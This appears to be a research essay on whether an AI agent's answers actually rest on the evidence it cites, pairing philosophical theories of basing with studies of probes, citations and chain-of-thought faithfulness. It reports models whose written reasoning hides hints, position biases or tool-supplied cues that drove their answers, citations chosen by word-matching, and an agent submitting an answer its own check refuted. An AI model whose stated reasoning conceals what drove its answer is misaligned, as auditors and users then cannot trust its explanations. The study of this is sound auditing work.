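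| Type of question | AUC before written reasoning, across five models |
|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Social | 0.993–0.998 |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

Written reasoning helped the models most on logical deduction, which suggests that they worked out many of those answers while writing. On the other questions, the answer was often predictable before the models wrote their reasoning. But the models had read the whole question by then, so an early answer may still have rested on the evidence in it. To catch the presuming agent, an auditor would have to apply the probe before the order record arrived.

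Two studies come closer to that. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a question requires a tool. On six sets of factual questions, its AUC was 0.67 to 0.80 for Qwen3-4B. On two of these sets, using a probe to decide when to search gave higher accuracy than any alternative tested, with 50 to 54% fewer searches. This suggests that many searches were unnecessary, but an agent may still use the result of a search it did not need. Wang, Peng and colleagues measured how strongly models favoured an answer before they received a crop of a photograph, using output probabilities rather than activations.

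A probe that appears to find an early answer may also be picking up something else, such as the candidate the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave models puzzles with several possible answers and examined their activations just before they first mentioned a wrong candidate and before they had named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to mention and another to predict its final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%) and the second 22.1% (chance was 18.6%). Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. In Qwen's conclusions, predictions of the final answer were at chance sixteen tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote it and 85.7% accurate one token before.

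If the shop's agent is about to write "The customer says it was late, so I'll check", a probe that detects "late" may therefore be detecting the next few words. Probes don't always do this. With Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, Han and colleagues could predict the final answer much better than they could predict the next mention. They changed the model, the task and the type of probe at the same time, so they can't tell which change made the difference.

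A model can also represent information that it does not use. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small model judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. A probe distinguished valid conclusions from sabotaged ones with an AUC of 0.96, although the model's answers did not reveal the difference. *Why2Speak* (2026) could predict which of five types of intervention was appropriate 50.6% of the time before the model began to reason, but only 33.5% of the time at the end (guessing would give 20%). The paper warns that "Decodability does not establish use". A probe might find that both of the shop's agents represent the parcel as arriving after the promised date, even though only one of them used this to answer.

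To test for use, researchers have to change the activations. Shih and colleagues first found the average difference between a model's activations for authoritative and doubtful wording, using prompts where the claim was true. Let $s$ be the direction of this difference, scaled to length 1, and $h_L$ and $h_H$ the activations for doubtful and authoritative versions of the same false claim. They replaced $h_L$ with:

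$$h_L' = h_L + (s^\top h_H - s^\top h_L)\,s$$

This swap gives the doubtful version the authoritative version's value along $s$ and leaves everything else at that layer unchanged. It was repeated at eight layers and also made in the opposite direction. The effects of the two swaps added up to 68% of the original difference in how often the model followed the claim in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Two fully effective swaps would total 200%, so the average swap reproduced only 34%, 28% and 15% of the difference. In Qwen, the effect was seven times that of the strongest control among random directions matched to the model's normal variation. In Llama it was only 1.2 times, and in OLMo the difference from the control was marginal.

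For Qwen at least, this is good evidence that the signal helps determine whether the model follows what it reads. The signal resembles one of Ye's structuring causes, since the claim supplies the answer "purple" and the signal affects whether the claim has that effect. But the signal transfers poorly to other subjects. On questions about objects' materials, swaps had a combined effect of 57% with a direction learned from those questions and 9% with one learned from questions about colour. Between countries and states, probes could identify authoritative wording almost perfectly, but swaps at a single layer changed the models' choices by at most 0.038. To use this method on order 4417, an auditor would probably have to find a new direction for questions about deliveries. The auditor would also need the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models rarely provide.

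## Do an agent's stated reasons show what its conclusion rests on?

An agent's written reasoning is much easier to obtain than its activations, and it often includes a reason for the conclusion. The shop's agent might write, "The record shows delivery on 6 May, three days after the promised date, so the order was late." The agent that presumed could write the same sentence. But some philosophers hold that taking something to be a good reason for a belief can be enough for the belief to rest on it, whatever caused the belief. If they are right, and if agents write down what they take to be good reasons, a single trace might show what a conclusion rests on.

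### The superstitious lawyer

The best-known argument for this view is Keith Lehrer's example from 1971, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. All the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed seven grisly murders, and everyone assumes that he also committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, so when they indicate that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, he believes it. He then re-examines the evidence and recognises that a complicated line of reasoning from it shows the same thing. But like everyone else, he wants to believe that one culprit committed all eight murders, and the reasoning alone can't overcome that desire, so only his faith in the cards sustains his belief.

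Lehrer thinks the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Knowledge requires a belief that rests on a good reason, so the lawyer's belief would then rest on the reasoning, even though the reasoning does not cause it. Alvin Goldman finds the example unconvincing. When he clearly imagines that the lawyer believes only because of the cards, it seems wrong to him to say that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, or is even justified in believing it.

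Lehrer and Goldman may be responding to different features of the case. The lawyer deserves some credit because he understands the argument and could explain it to a jury. But he would still have believed in his client's innocence if the argument had turned out to be flawed, and this is the feature that should worry someone auditing an agent.

Joseph Tolliver sided with Lehrer and worked out what the lawyer's meta-belief has to involve. On his account, slightly simplified, a person bases a belief $b$ on a reason $r$ if and only if:

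1. She believes both $b$ and $r$.
2. She believes that the truth of $r$ is evidence for the truth of $b$.
3. If she came to believe $r$ for the first time now, she would become more confident that $b$ is at least as likely as she currently thinks.

The third condition gives basing a direction. Suppose a physics student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. She knows that each can be calculated from the other, so she regards each as evidence for the other. But her belief about the period rests on her belief about the length, not the other way round. Tolliver's explanation is that learning the length would make her more confident about the period, whereas the period can't make her more confident about the length, because she calculated the period from the length.

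An agent's reasoning might reveal whether it meets the first two conditions. The third concerns whether the evidence would change the agent's confidence, which a trace of one run does not normally show. An agent can argue well from the dates and still fail this condition if they would make no difference to its confidence in "late".

Helen Longino and Robert Audi hold that a meta-belief is necessary but not sufficient, because the reason must also cause the belief, and not through a deviant causal chain. On their view, the lawyer's belief does not rest on the reasoning, and an agent's stated reason could show at most that the agent has the meta-belief.

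### Ezekiel and the required citation

The encyclopedia's main example of why a meta-belief is not sufficient is Ezekiel, a cult member who trusts every word of Exidor, the cult's leader. Exidor assures him that faith in God is a good reason for all his other beliefs. Ezekiel now has the meta-belief that his faith is a good reason for, say, his belief that it is raining. But his belief that it is raining still rests on seeing the rain.

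Other cases suggest that a meta-belief isn't necessary either. Young children are a problem here, as they are for Ye's account, and a defender can give much the same reply, that direct awareness of the connection is enough. This reply doesn't help with subconscious reasons, because people can't judge a reason to be good if they are unaware of it.

Keith Korcz's causal-doxastic theory allows for all of these cases. In simplified form, it says that a belief rests on a reason if at least one of the following is true:

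- The reason helps to cause or sustain the belief through the person's own beliefs, perceptions, sensations and inferences, and she has not rejected it as a reason.
- She has a meta-belief, or a direct awareness, that it is a good reason for the belief. She has this view because of the reason and the belief themselves, and she has no contrary view.

The lawyer qualifies under the second clause because he formed his view of the argument by working through it. Ezekiel does not, because he got his from Exidor. Subconscious reasons can qualify under the first clause without a meta-belief.

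Critics object that Korcz has just joined two theories together, when a single concept should have a single explanation. The encyclopedia replies on his behalf that people can take account of a reason either by being moved by it or by reflecting on it, and that a theory that ignored reflection would leave out something distinctive about human thought. This explains why both matter, but not why either alone should be enough for a belief to rest on a reason. The lawyer, for example, reflected on the argument and judged it correctly, but it did not sustain his belief.

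An agent whose prompt requires a citation for every sentence is in a similar position to Ezekiel, because it will name a source for its answer whether or not it has weighed that source. But Exidor told Ezekiel which reason to accept, whereas a prompt usually lets the agent choose which source to cite, so the choice may depend on what the sources contain.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested what a model's choice of citation depends on. They gave models five passages per question and required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence. They then copied four words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the model again. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot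 summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

The model's citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These moves weren't due to chance, because the model always chose its most likely next word, so it would have repeated its original answer if nothing had changed. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better overall.

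This is good evidence that some citations depend on matching words rather than on which passage best supports the claim. It does not show that the original citations were wrong, since the planted words also made the altered passage appear to give the claim some support. An unchanged citation does not show that the model used the passage, either. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a model that names the capital of Germany from what it learned in training, then cites a document that gives the same answer. The citation is correct even though the answer does not depend on the document.

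### From a sentence to a reason

Suppose an agent explains its answer by writing "the record shows that it was late." Before concluding that the answer rests on the record, an auditor has to establish that the agent considers the record a good reason for its answer, and that the answer rests on the record because the agent considers it one.

The sentence alone does not establish that the agent has a meta-belief. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) points out that a model reasoning step by step is still producing words that are likely to follow the prompt, and argues that systems built on language models usually do not really have beliefs. An auditor can avoid part of this dispute by using "belief" in the functional sense and looking at what else the agent does. If the shop's agent calculates compensation for a three-day delay, or stops to investigate when the courier's website gives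 a different date, it is treating the record as evidence.

Software can make a basic version of this comparison. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) break a user's request into separate requirements. For each one, they record whether the agent's next action treats it as settled, whether the agent's own text contains evidence that settles it, and whether the tool results do. They classify four of the eight possible combinations as mismatches between what the agent does and what the trace supports. But if the two versions of the shop's agent write the same text, they get the same label, because both treat the question as settled and both traces contain the dates.

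Even if the presuming agent has the meta-belief, its answer may rest on something else. A manager who has already decided to hire a friend may read his CV carefully and correctly conclude that it is strong, but she would have hired him anyway. Likewise, the presuming agent could settle on "late" before reading the dates, then correctly judge that they prove the parcel was late.

### Labelling the steps of AI scientists

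The largest study of how agents write about evidence is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). It collected more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains, with tasks such as simulating molecules, planning chemical syntheses and identifying unknown ions in a solution. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have since overtaken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in a sample of 626 traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments. It also linked the steps, for example with an "informs" link from an observation to a judgment that interprets it.

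In 68% of traces, the agent gathered evidence that it never used, meaning no "informs" link led from it to anything later. Only 26% contained a refutation-driven revision, in which evidence led the agent to replace a hypothesis. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that current agents carry out scientific workflows without reasoning scientifically.

The 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused item, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Every tool result counts as evidence, even a list of files, so agents that make more tool calls have more chances to leave something unused. This may be why the rate was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (81%), the best performer, than for GPT-OSS-120B (35%). It may also be why the rate was higher in routine workflows (82%) than in tasks that required agents to test hypotheses (60%).

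The labelling model was also instructed to use only what the text stated explicitly and to leave out uncertain links. An agent that used a result without saying so would therefore appear to have ignored it. The labelling can also miss explicit references. In the study's example of unused evidence, an agent trying to identify a molecule received a list of 20 candidates, including the right one. Two messages later, it wrote that it was looking back at the list and would focus on candidates with methyl ester groups, and it then tested a methyl ester. The agent failed to work through the list properly, but the list may well have influenced what it tried next.

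The figure for revisions is hard to interpret because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no need to revise it. The paper also reports the figure inconsistently, giving 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for GPT-4o in its table of results by model but 4% and 1% in the accompanying text.

A contradiction that the agent states but never resolves is more telling. According to the labels, this happens in 23% of Claude's traces. In one of these, Claude compared a simulated spectrum of its candidate, an isopropyl ester, with the experimental one. A signal that should have come from three hydrogen atoms came from six. Claude wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer because simulations can have errors, so the answer did not rest on the comparison.

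Three experts reviewed 25 of the traces to validate the labels. They agreed with the labelling model 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was only 0.067 among the experts. A low kappa is less worrying here because the experts marked nearly every label correct, and two people who approve almost everything will mostly agree by chance. The larger problem is that the experts appear to have rated labels and links that the model had already produced. Their approval therefore does little to show whether the model left out links, and evidence counts as unused when its link is missing.

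A link between the evidence and a judgment doesn't show that the judgment rests on that evidence either. If the presuming agent writes that 6 May is later than 3 May, the labelling model should link the order record to that judgment, just as it would for the agent that compared the dates. The labels describe how an agent presents its reasoning, and are most useful when the presentation itself is flawed, as with the isopropyl ester.

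### Beliefs before and after the evidence

An agent's reasoning would be more informative if it recorded how confident the agent was before it saw each piece of evidence. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, software that requires this. The agent enters each hypothesis it proposes in a registry, with a probability and a rationale. After a test, the agent attaches the result, says whether it supports or refutes the hypothesis, and enters a new probability. The software accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the probability is at least 0.8, and "refuted" only if it is at most 0.2. The agent can't delete or overwrite earlier entries.

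Takahara and Mizoguchi asked the agent which crystal structures are most stable in a particular computer model of atomic forces, and why. The agent had some prior knowledge of the materials but not of the answers. On one question, GPT-5.5 initially gave a plausible textbook mechanism a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It gave another explanation 0.45, raised it to 0.83 after two tests, and included it in its final rule.

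They also compared three runs under the protocol with three runs of an ordinary planning agent on the same model. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. Some of this difference comes from the counting method. Under the protocol, any entry that changed a probability automatically counted as a belief update, but the planning agent had no tool for making such entries and could only have updated its beliefs in free text.

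The registry comes close to recording what Tolliver's third condition requires, since it shows whether the agent's stated confidence rose when the evidence arrived. A fall is especially informative, because an agent that looks only for confirmation would have little reason to record one. But the beliefs are, in Takahara and Mizoguchi's words, "elicited rather than computed". The agent chooses both numbers and certifies whether its own results are trustworthy enough to count. An agent that presumed the parcel was late could enter 0.60 before the lookup and 0.95 after it, and the protocol doesn't check whether a different record would have led it to enter a lower number.

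Every hypothesis with a recorded starting probability above 0.7 ended as "supported", which leaves some doubt about how severe the tests were. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough. The first explanation is at least partly right, because many of these hypotheses combined earlier ones that already had supporting evidence.

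### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test whether written reasoning reflects what drove an answer by introducing an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In an early experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position on new questions, even when it was wrong. The models wrote detailed arguments for their choices and never mentioned the position.

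Chen and colleagues (2025) instead added a hint such as "the answer is C". Models usually chose the suggested answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues describe another case, in which a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4 and wrote out a calculation that ended in 4. The written calculation did not reveal how the model reached its answer, but an analysis of its activations showed that it had used the presuming agent's method of working backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to the hinted answer.

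An omission doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites Zaman and Srivastava's argument that a model may leave out an influence because it had limited room to write, which makes its reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful. If the shop's agent relied on both the dates and the customer's wording but mentioned only the dates, the dates would still be a real reason for its conclusion. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the difference in terms of two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. Information can take both routes at once, and reasoning that agrees with the answer may have contributed nothing to it.

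Written reasoning may be less complete when information comes from tools, as most of an agent's evidence does. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models questions with two opposing sides, along with a cue about the user's preference, such as liberal or conservative views. The cue's text was the same whether it appeared in the user's message or in a tool result. Among answers that matched the preference, the reasoning of every model was less likely to include a decision to tailor the answer when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Across all runs with a cue, answers that followed the preference without stating this decision in the reasoning were also more common when the cue came from a tool. Telling the models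 that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this second gap by at most 7 points.

Gema and colleagues measured whether the reasoning reports a decision to use the cue. Such a report goes further than mentioning the cue, but it doesn't establish that the cue caused the answer. Depending on the condition, 43 to 58% of answers matched the preference. Because there were only two sides, some of those matches are probably coincidences, and in those cases there was no influence to report. If cues from tools also influenced answers less often, that could explain part of the difference. A user's politics is not evidence for an answer, so models may be more likely to report the facts they rely on.

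In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave a forecasting model news articles, removed one, and compared the forecasts and reasoning before and after. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning did not change to reflect it. When they inserted fabricated evidence, its influence was missing from the reasoning only 2.9% of the time. Probes trained on the model's activations tracked changes in its forecasts better than its reasoning did (correlations of 0.57 and 0.22).

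They also found that a larger version of the model, when made to answer before reasoning, usually gave the same forecast as it did after reasoning. The articles were already in the prompt, so those early forecasts may well have rested on them. But the model cannot have arrived at a forecast through its written reasoning if it would have given the same forecast without it.

How much the written reasoning matters seems to depend on whether the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and other research showing that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and checks whether they affect what follows, and it similarly links the causal role of reasoning to the difficulty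 of the task. Comparing two dates is easy for current models, so an agent's written reasoning is least informative on questions like order 4417.

A mismatch between reasoning and answer can also be an ordinary mistake. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) asked models to write an intermediate structure and then derive an answer from it. On one dataset, the paper's measure of unfaithfulness between the structure and the answer was as high as 0.63, but it fell to 0.03 or less when a tool derived the answer instead. The models had mostly tried to follow what they wrote but made mistakes in doing so.

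### Do language models lack basing altogether?

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing. He applies the idea of basing to explanations and actions, holding that a model understands what it is doing only if it chooses its actions because of a correct explanation. He tested this on two tasks, making compiled code run faster and tuning a neural network's training. At each step the model chose a change and explained how it would help.

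| Task | The change improved the result | The explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up compiled code | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning a neural network | 60% | 90% |

In the first task, the model often succeeded even though its explanation was wrong. In the second, it usually diagnosed the problem correctly but often chose a change that did not help. Chacón Sartori concludes that correct explanations did not cause the successful actions in either task.

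These figures do not show whether the model acted on its explanations, because people can act on a belief even when the belief is false or the action fails. In one of his examples, the model recommended a technique called vectorization to reduce cache misses, which are delays in fetching data. The code ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed the same. The model may still have recommended vectorization because it expected fewer cache misses, in which case its action rested on its explanation and its success was lucky. In the other task, the model correctly diagnosed unstable training and limited the size of each update, which is a standard remedy. The error then rose from 0.77 to 1.17, but the model still appears to have acted on its diagnosis.

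To test the connection between the model's explanation and its action, Chacón Sartori would need to change the explanation and see whether the action changed too. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) suggests that it often would, because it finds that agents generally carry out the decisions they state and that they go wrong earlier, when they draw those decisions from their reasoning. But the measured rate of mismatches between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold, depending on whether the researchers inferred the stated decision from free text or had the agent mark it explicitly.

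Chacón Sartori acknowledges that two tasks can show only that explanation and success sometimes diverge, not how often. He rightly requires an auditor to assess basing separately from the quality of an explanation, and the same requirement applies to evidence and conclusions. But the broader claim that models' outputs lack basing is hard to reconcile with how agents behave when their answers can't come from prior knowledge. For example, Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files, and agents reported most of them when the agents had received every relevant line, but almost none when they had not. Those reports depended on what the agents had read, whatever reasons they gave.

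## Is the right test whether the conclusion would have changed without the evidence?

Smyth and colleagues' experiment with planted defects suggests a simple test for basing: a conclusion rests on a piece of evidence if and only if the agent would not have reached the conclusion without it. The test works for the shop's two agents. Without the dates for order 4417, the agent that compares them would not have answered "late", but the agent that presumes would have.

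### When either reason would be enough

The test fails when someone believes something for two reasons and either would be enough. Neta's *Basing Is Conjuring* describes So-Hyun, who sees a hairless dog and recalls that dogs like it are typically Chinese Cresteds. At the same moment, her friend points at the dog and calls it a Chinese Crested. Suppose both reasons sustain her belief. She would still have held it from memory if her friend had said nothing, and on her friend's word if she had remembered nothing. By the test, her belief rests on neither reason, although she is using both.

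Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre. The table would stay up with only the corner legs or only the centre leg.

The test has a similar problem with pre-emption, in which one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, repeats an example from Jonathan Kvanvig. A timer switches on a lamp at 7 pm, and a person would have switched it on if the timer had failed. The timer caused the lamp to come on, even though the lamp would have come on without it.

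Theories of causation have trouble with the same cases. On one influential theory, one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that this theory needs refinement. Andreas and Guenther (2022) list overdetermination and pre-emption among the problem cases for such theories.

An agent is in So-Hyun's position whenever its prior knowledge and the evidence it retrieves lead to the same answer. If it would have given that answer without the evidence, the simple test implies that the evidence was not a basis for the answer, even if the agent read the evidence carefully and reasoned from it.

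### Swain's backup reasons

Marshall Swain developed a more complicated test between 1979 and 1985. On his account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it or is a *pseudo-overdeterminant* of it, which is roughly a reason that does not cause the belief but would if the actual causes were absent. To check, we imagine that those causes are absent but the person still has both the reason and the belief, changing as little else as possible. If the reason would then cause the belief, the belief rests on it. So-Hyun's belief rests on both of her reasons, because Swain counts overdetermining reasons as causes.

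Swain's test considers only situations in which the person still has the belief. This makes it different from asking whether the reason would have caused the belief if the actual cause hadn't. Korcz points out that without the actual cause, a person might have acted differently, stepped in front of a bus and never formed the belief. Swain's condition can still hold in such a case, because it doesn't cover situations in which she lacks the belief.

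This feature lets Swain say that the superstitious lawyer's belief rests on his reasoning. Without the cards, the lawyer's desire to blame one culprit for all eight murders would have led him to think his client guilty. But Swain asks us to imagine that the lawyer lacks the cards and still believes his client is innocent. The desire must then be absent, because it would have prevented that belief. The reasoning would now cause the belief, since only the desire had stopped it from convincing him.

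This seems too generous, since it sets aside the obstacle that made the reasoning ineffective. Turri objects that a reason must make a difference and that a backup makes none. In his example, a reserve pitcher sits in the clubhouse while the starting pitcher wins the game. The reserve would have pitched and won if the starter hadn't played, so he is a pseudo-overdeterminant of the victory, but he did nothing to bring it about.

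Korcz adds the case of a doubtful lawyer. The cards convince her that her client is innocent purely because of his character. The evidence shows that he couldn't have obtained the murder weapon, but she dismisses it because it has nothing to do with his character, so her belief does not rest on it. Without the card reading, however, she would not have doubted the evidence, and it would have convinced her. Swain's test therefore counts the rejected evidence as a basis for her belief.

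There can be more than one backup. If the original lawyer had also visited a fortune-teller, her word might have replaced the cards, and the reasoning would still have had no effect. Kvanvig suggested that Swain could handle this case by imagining the fortune-teller away too, and Korcz agrees that the theory needs this change.

Bondy and Carter say that philosophers widely reject the pseudo-overdetermination condition, though Bondy has proposed an account that includes it. According to *Epistemic Reasons II*, Swain held his theory partly because he also analysed causation in counterfactual terms, an approach that has since become unpopular.

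### The pendulum

Tolliver's case of the student and the pendulum is also an objection to Swain, whose test gets the direction of basing wrong in this case. The student measured the pendulum's length and calculated its period from that. Suppose she had not measured the length but still held both beliefs. Her belief about the period would then cause her belief about the length, because she can calculate either from the other. Swain's test therefore implies that her actual belief about the length rests on her belief about the period.

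The encyclopedia suggests the reply that the student might have to make a new inference before the period could support the length. If the test does not allow new inferences, the period no longer counts as a basis. The lawyer's reasoning could still pass, because he has already worked through it.

An agent can have the same problem. Suppose the shop's agent reads both dates for order 4417 and writes the note "three days late". An auditor then deletes the delivery date from the agent's prompt, but the agent works it out from the promised date and the note, and still tells the customer that the parcel arrived on 6 May. The note now supports the delivery date, but it didn't when the agent first read the record. The encyclopedia's reply is hard to apply here, because the auditor can't easily prevent the model from making a new inference while still letting it answer.

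### Dispositions to revise a belief

A different account concerns the believer's dispositions, or standing tendencies. Evans (2013) proposed that a belief rests on a reason if and only if the person is disposed to revise the belief when she loses the reason. Schönherr (2022), in *Doxastic justification through dispositions to cause*, explains how this account handles overdetermination, where several reasons are each enough for a belief. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, but the foam *masks* its fragility by keeping it from breaking. Similarly, if someone has ten reasons that are each enough for a belief, losing one shouldn't make her give up the belief. She may still be disposed to revise it, but the other nine reasons mask the disposition. Her belief can therefore rest on all ten.

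Evans also requires the change to be a *revision*, which is a cognitive process. If a surgeon removes a brain tumour and a belief disappears with it, the belief did not rest on the tumour. The requirement excludes some deviant causes, but we still need to know which processes count as revision. Vahid, in *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation*, argues against using dispositions to exclude deviant causal chains.

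Masking also makes the account hard to test. If an agent keeps its answer after an auditor withdraws the record, the agent may have no disposition to revise the answer, or something else may be masking that disposition. To tell which, the auditor has to remove whatever might be masking the disposition and repeat the test.

Evans's account may also be less of an alternative to the counterfactual test than it seems. Schönherr, citing Bondy's 2016 paper, notes that some philosophers think statements about dispositions reduce to statements about what would happen. If they do, Evans's account is also counterfactual. Evans was open to this reduction, though he had serious reservations. He also accepted that his theory might be a kind of causal theory, if a reason must sustain a belief for a person to be disposed to revise the belief on losing that reason.

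Another difficulty is that testing for a disposition can change it. *Finkish Dispositions* describes a fragile object that would stop being fragile as soon as something struck it, so it would not break. It also describes the reverse, in which the test gives an object a disposition it did not have. Either could happen when an auditor deletes a delivery date to see whether an agent's answer changes. An agent that normally ignores the dates might notice the empty field and only then start checking the record, so its answer would change even though the date had no influence on the original answer. An agent that normally compares the dates might instead take the customer's word when one is missing, and give the same answer even though the original rested on the dates.

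Schönherr uses dispositions to argue that a reason can justify a belief without causing it. His example is Judy, a juror who decides that a defendant is guilty as soon as she sees his strange moustache. She then listens carefully to conclusive evidence of his guilt. The moustache still sustains her belief. But she would revise the belief if the evidence were discredited, and keep it if the defendant shaved and the evidence remained sound. Schönherr compares the evidence to a thermostat that monitors an office in mild weather. It controls the temperature even though it has not yet had to switch on the heating.

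Some philosophers think the evidence must also help to sustain such a belief, because otherwise the believer is merely lucky to have good evidence for it. Schönherr replies with the case of Helen, who believes there is ice cream in her freezer because she has an irrational fear of running out. Her roommate has also told her that there is some. Helen's fear would have produced the belief even if the roommate had said nothing, whether the roommate's word helps to sustain the belief or is only a backup. So Helen would be no less lucky to have good evidence if the roommate's word did help to sustain her belief.

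This argument concerns justification, and Schönherr acknowledges a strong intuitive case for a causal account of basing, since the reasons for which someone believes something should explain why she believes it. But Judy is a good model for the shop, because an agent that starts with a presumption and reliably drops it when the record contradicts it protects the customer just as well as one that starts with the record.

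### Four hidden cases for order 4417

In ordinary cases, the causal and doxastic accounts agree. Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, describe Sam, who believes it will rain. If she believes this because she trusts a forecast, the forecast causes her belief and she considers it a good reason. If she has seen the forecast but doesn't trust it, and believes it will rain because she woke up feeling sure of it, the forecast doesn't cause her belief and she doesn't consider it a good reason. Bondy and Carter explain that people usually regulate their beliefs by the reasons they consider good.

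The accounts give different results when an agent has a second way to reach its answer. The table lists four ways the shop's agent might have reached "late". As before, the presumption is that the customer is right, withdrawal deletes the delivery date, and reversal changes it to 2 May. The last three columns show whether the original answer rests on the record under each account.

| What produced "late" | After withdrawal | After reversal | Causal account | Doxastic account | Swain's counterfactual account |
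|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record alone | No longer "late", unless the agent falls back on the customer's word | "On time" | Yes | Yes, if it considers the dates a good reason | Yes |
| The presumption alone | "Late" | "Late" | No | Yes, if it considers the dates a good reason | No, if it would ignore the dates even without the presumption |
| Both, each sufficient | "Late" | "On time" if the record outweighs the presumption, otherwise "late" | Yes | Yes, if it considers the dates a good reason | Yes |
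| The presumption, with the record as a backup | "Late" | "Late", unless it checks its presumption against the record | No | Yes, if it considers the dates a good reason | Yes |

The causal verdicts assume that the record influences the answer through a comparison of the dates, not through a deviant causal chain. Even then, the verdict on the agent with two sufficient grounds is questionable. Turri counts overdetermining reasons as causes, but he also argues that causes make a difference, and removing either ground alone would not change this agent's answer. He admits he has no clear intuitions about such cases. McCain's conditions avoid some of the difficulty by setting aside backup causes.

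The doxastic column is the same in every row because the table uses the version of the account on which a belief rests on whatever the agent considers a good reason for it. All four agents could correctly judge that the dates show a late delivery. Turri objects to this version with the example of Martin, a philosopher who knows two good reasons to believe in life elsewhere in the universe, that there is water on Mars and that the conditions for life are abundant. Martin is so worn out by months of looking for a job that only the second reason influences him. This version implies that his belief rests on both reasons, but it seems possible to recognise two good reasons and believe for only one. The version that also requires a reason to cause the belief gives the same verdicts as the causal column, as long as the agent considers the dates a good reason.

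Swain's account treats the backup like the reasons that were at work, whereas the causal account treats it like those that were not. On Evans's account, the answer rests on the record when the record is at work alone or together with the presumption, but not when the presumption is at work alone. When both are at work, the presumption masks the agent's disposition to revise. When the record is a backup, the verdict depends on whether the agent resembles Judy. If the agent would drop its answer on losing the record, the answer rests on the record even though the presumption produced it. But the agent would then respond to withdrawal differently from the way shown in the table, which assumes that the presumption is enough to maintain the answer.

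### What persistence and change can show

After the evidence is withdrawn, three of the four agents normally still answer "late", including one that used the record. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the evidence had no effect. Zhang and Li's definition of an evidence-grounded answer is stricter than the causal account here, because it requires the agent to change its answer after withdrawal or say that the data do not settle the question. This is sensible for a shop that wants its agent to admit when a date is missing, but an agent can fail the requirement even though its original answer rested partly on the record.

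To find out more, the auditor can remove the presumption as well. For example, a warehouse manager could ask neutrally whether order 4417 arrived before or after the promised date. Suppose the agent answers "late" at these rates:

- 98% of the time with the customer's question and the full record
- 95% with the customer's question and no delivery date
- 96% with the neutral question and the full record
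- 10% with the neutral question and no delivery date

Removing the date lowers the rate by 3 percentage points when the customer asks and by 86 when the manager does. The auditor would need roughly 600 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect, but a handful would usually reveal the larger one. The comparison shows that the agent can use the record, but not whether the record was active or only a backup when the customer asked, since either would produce a large effect once the presumption was gone.

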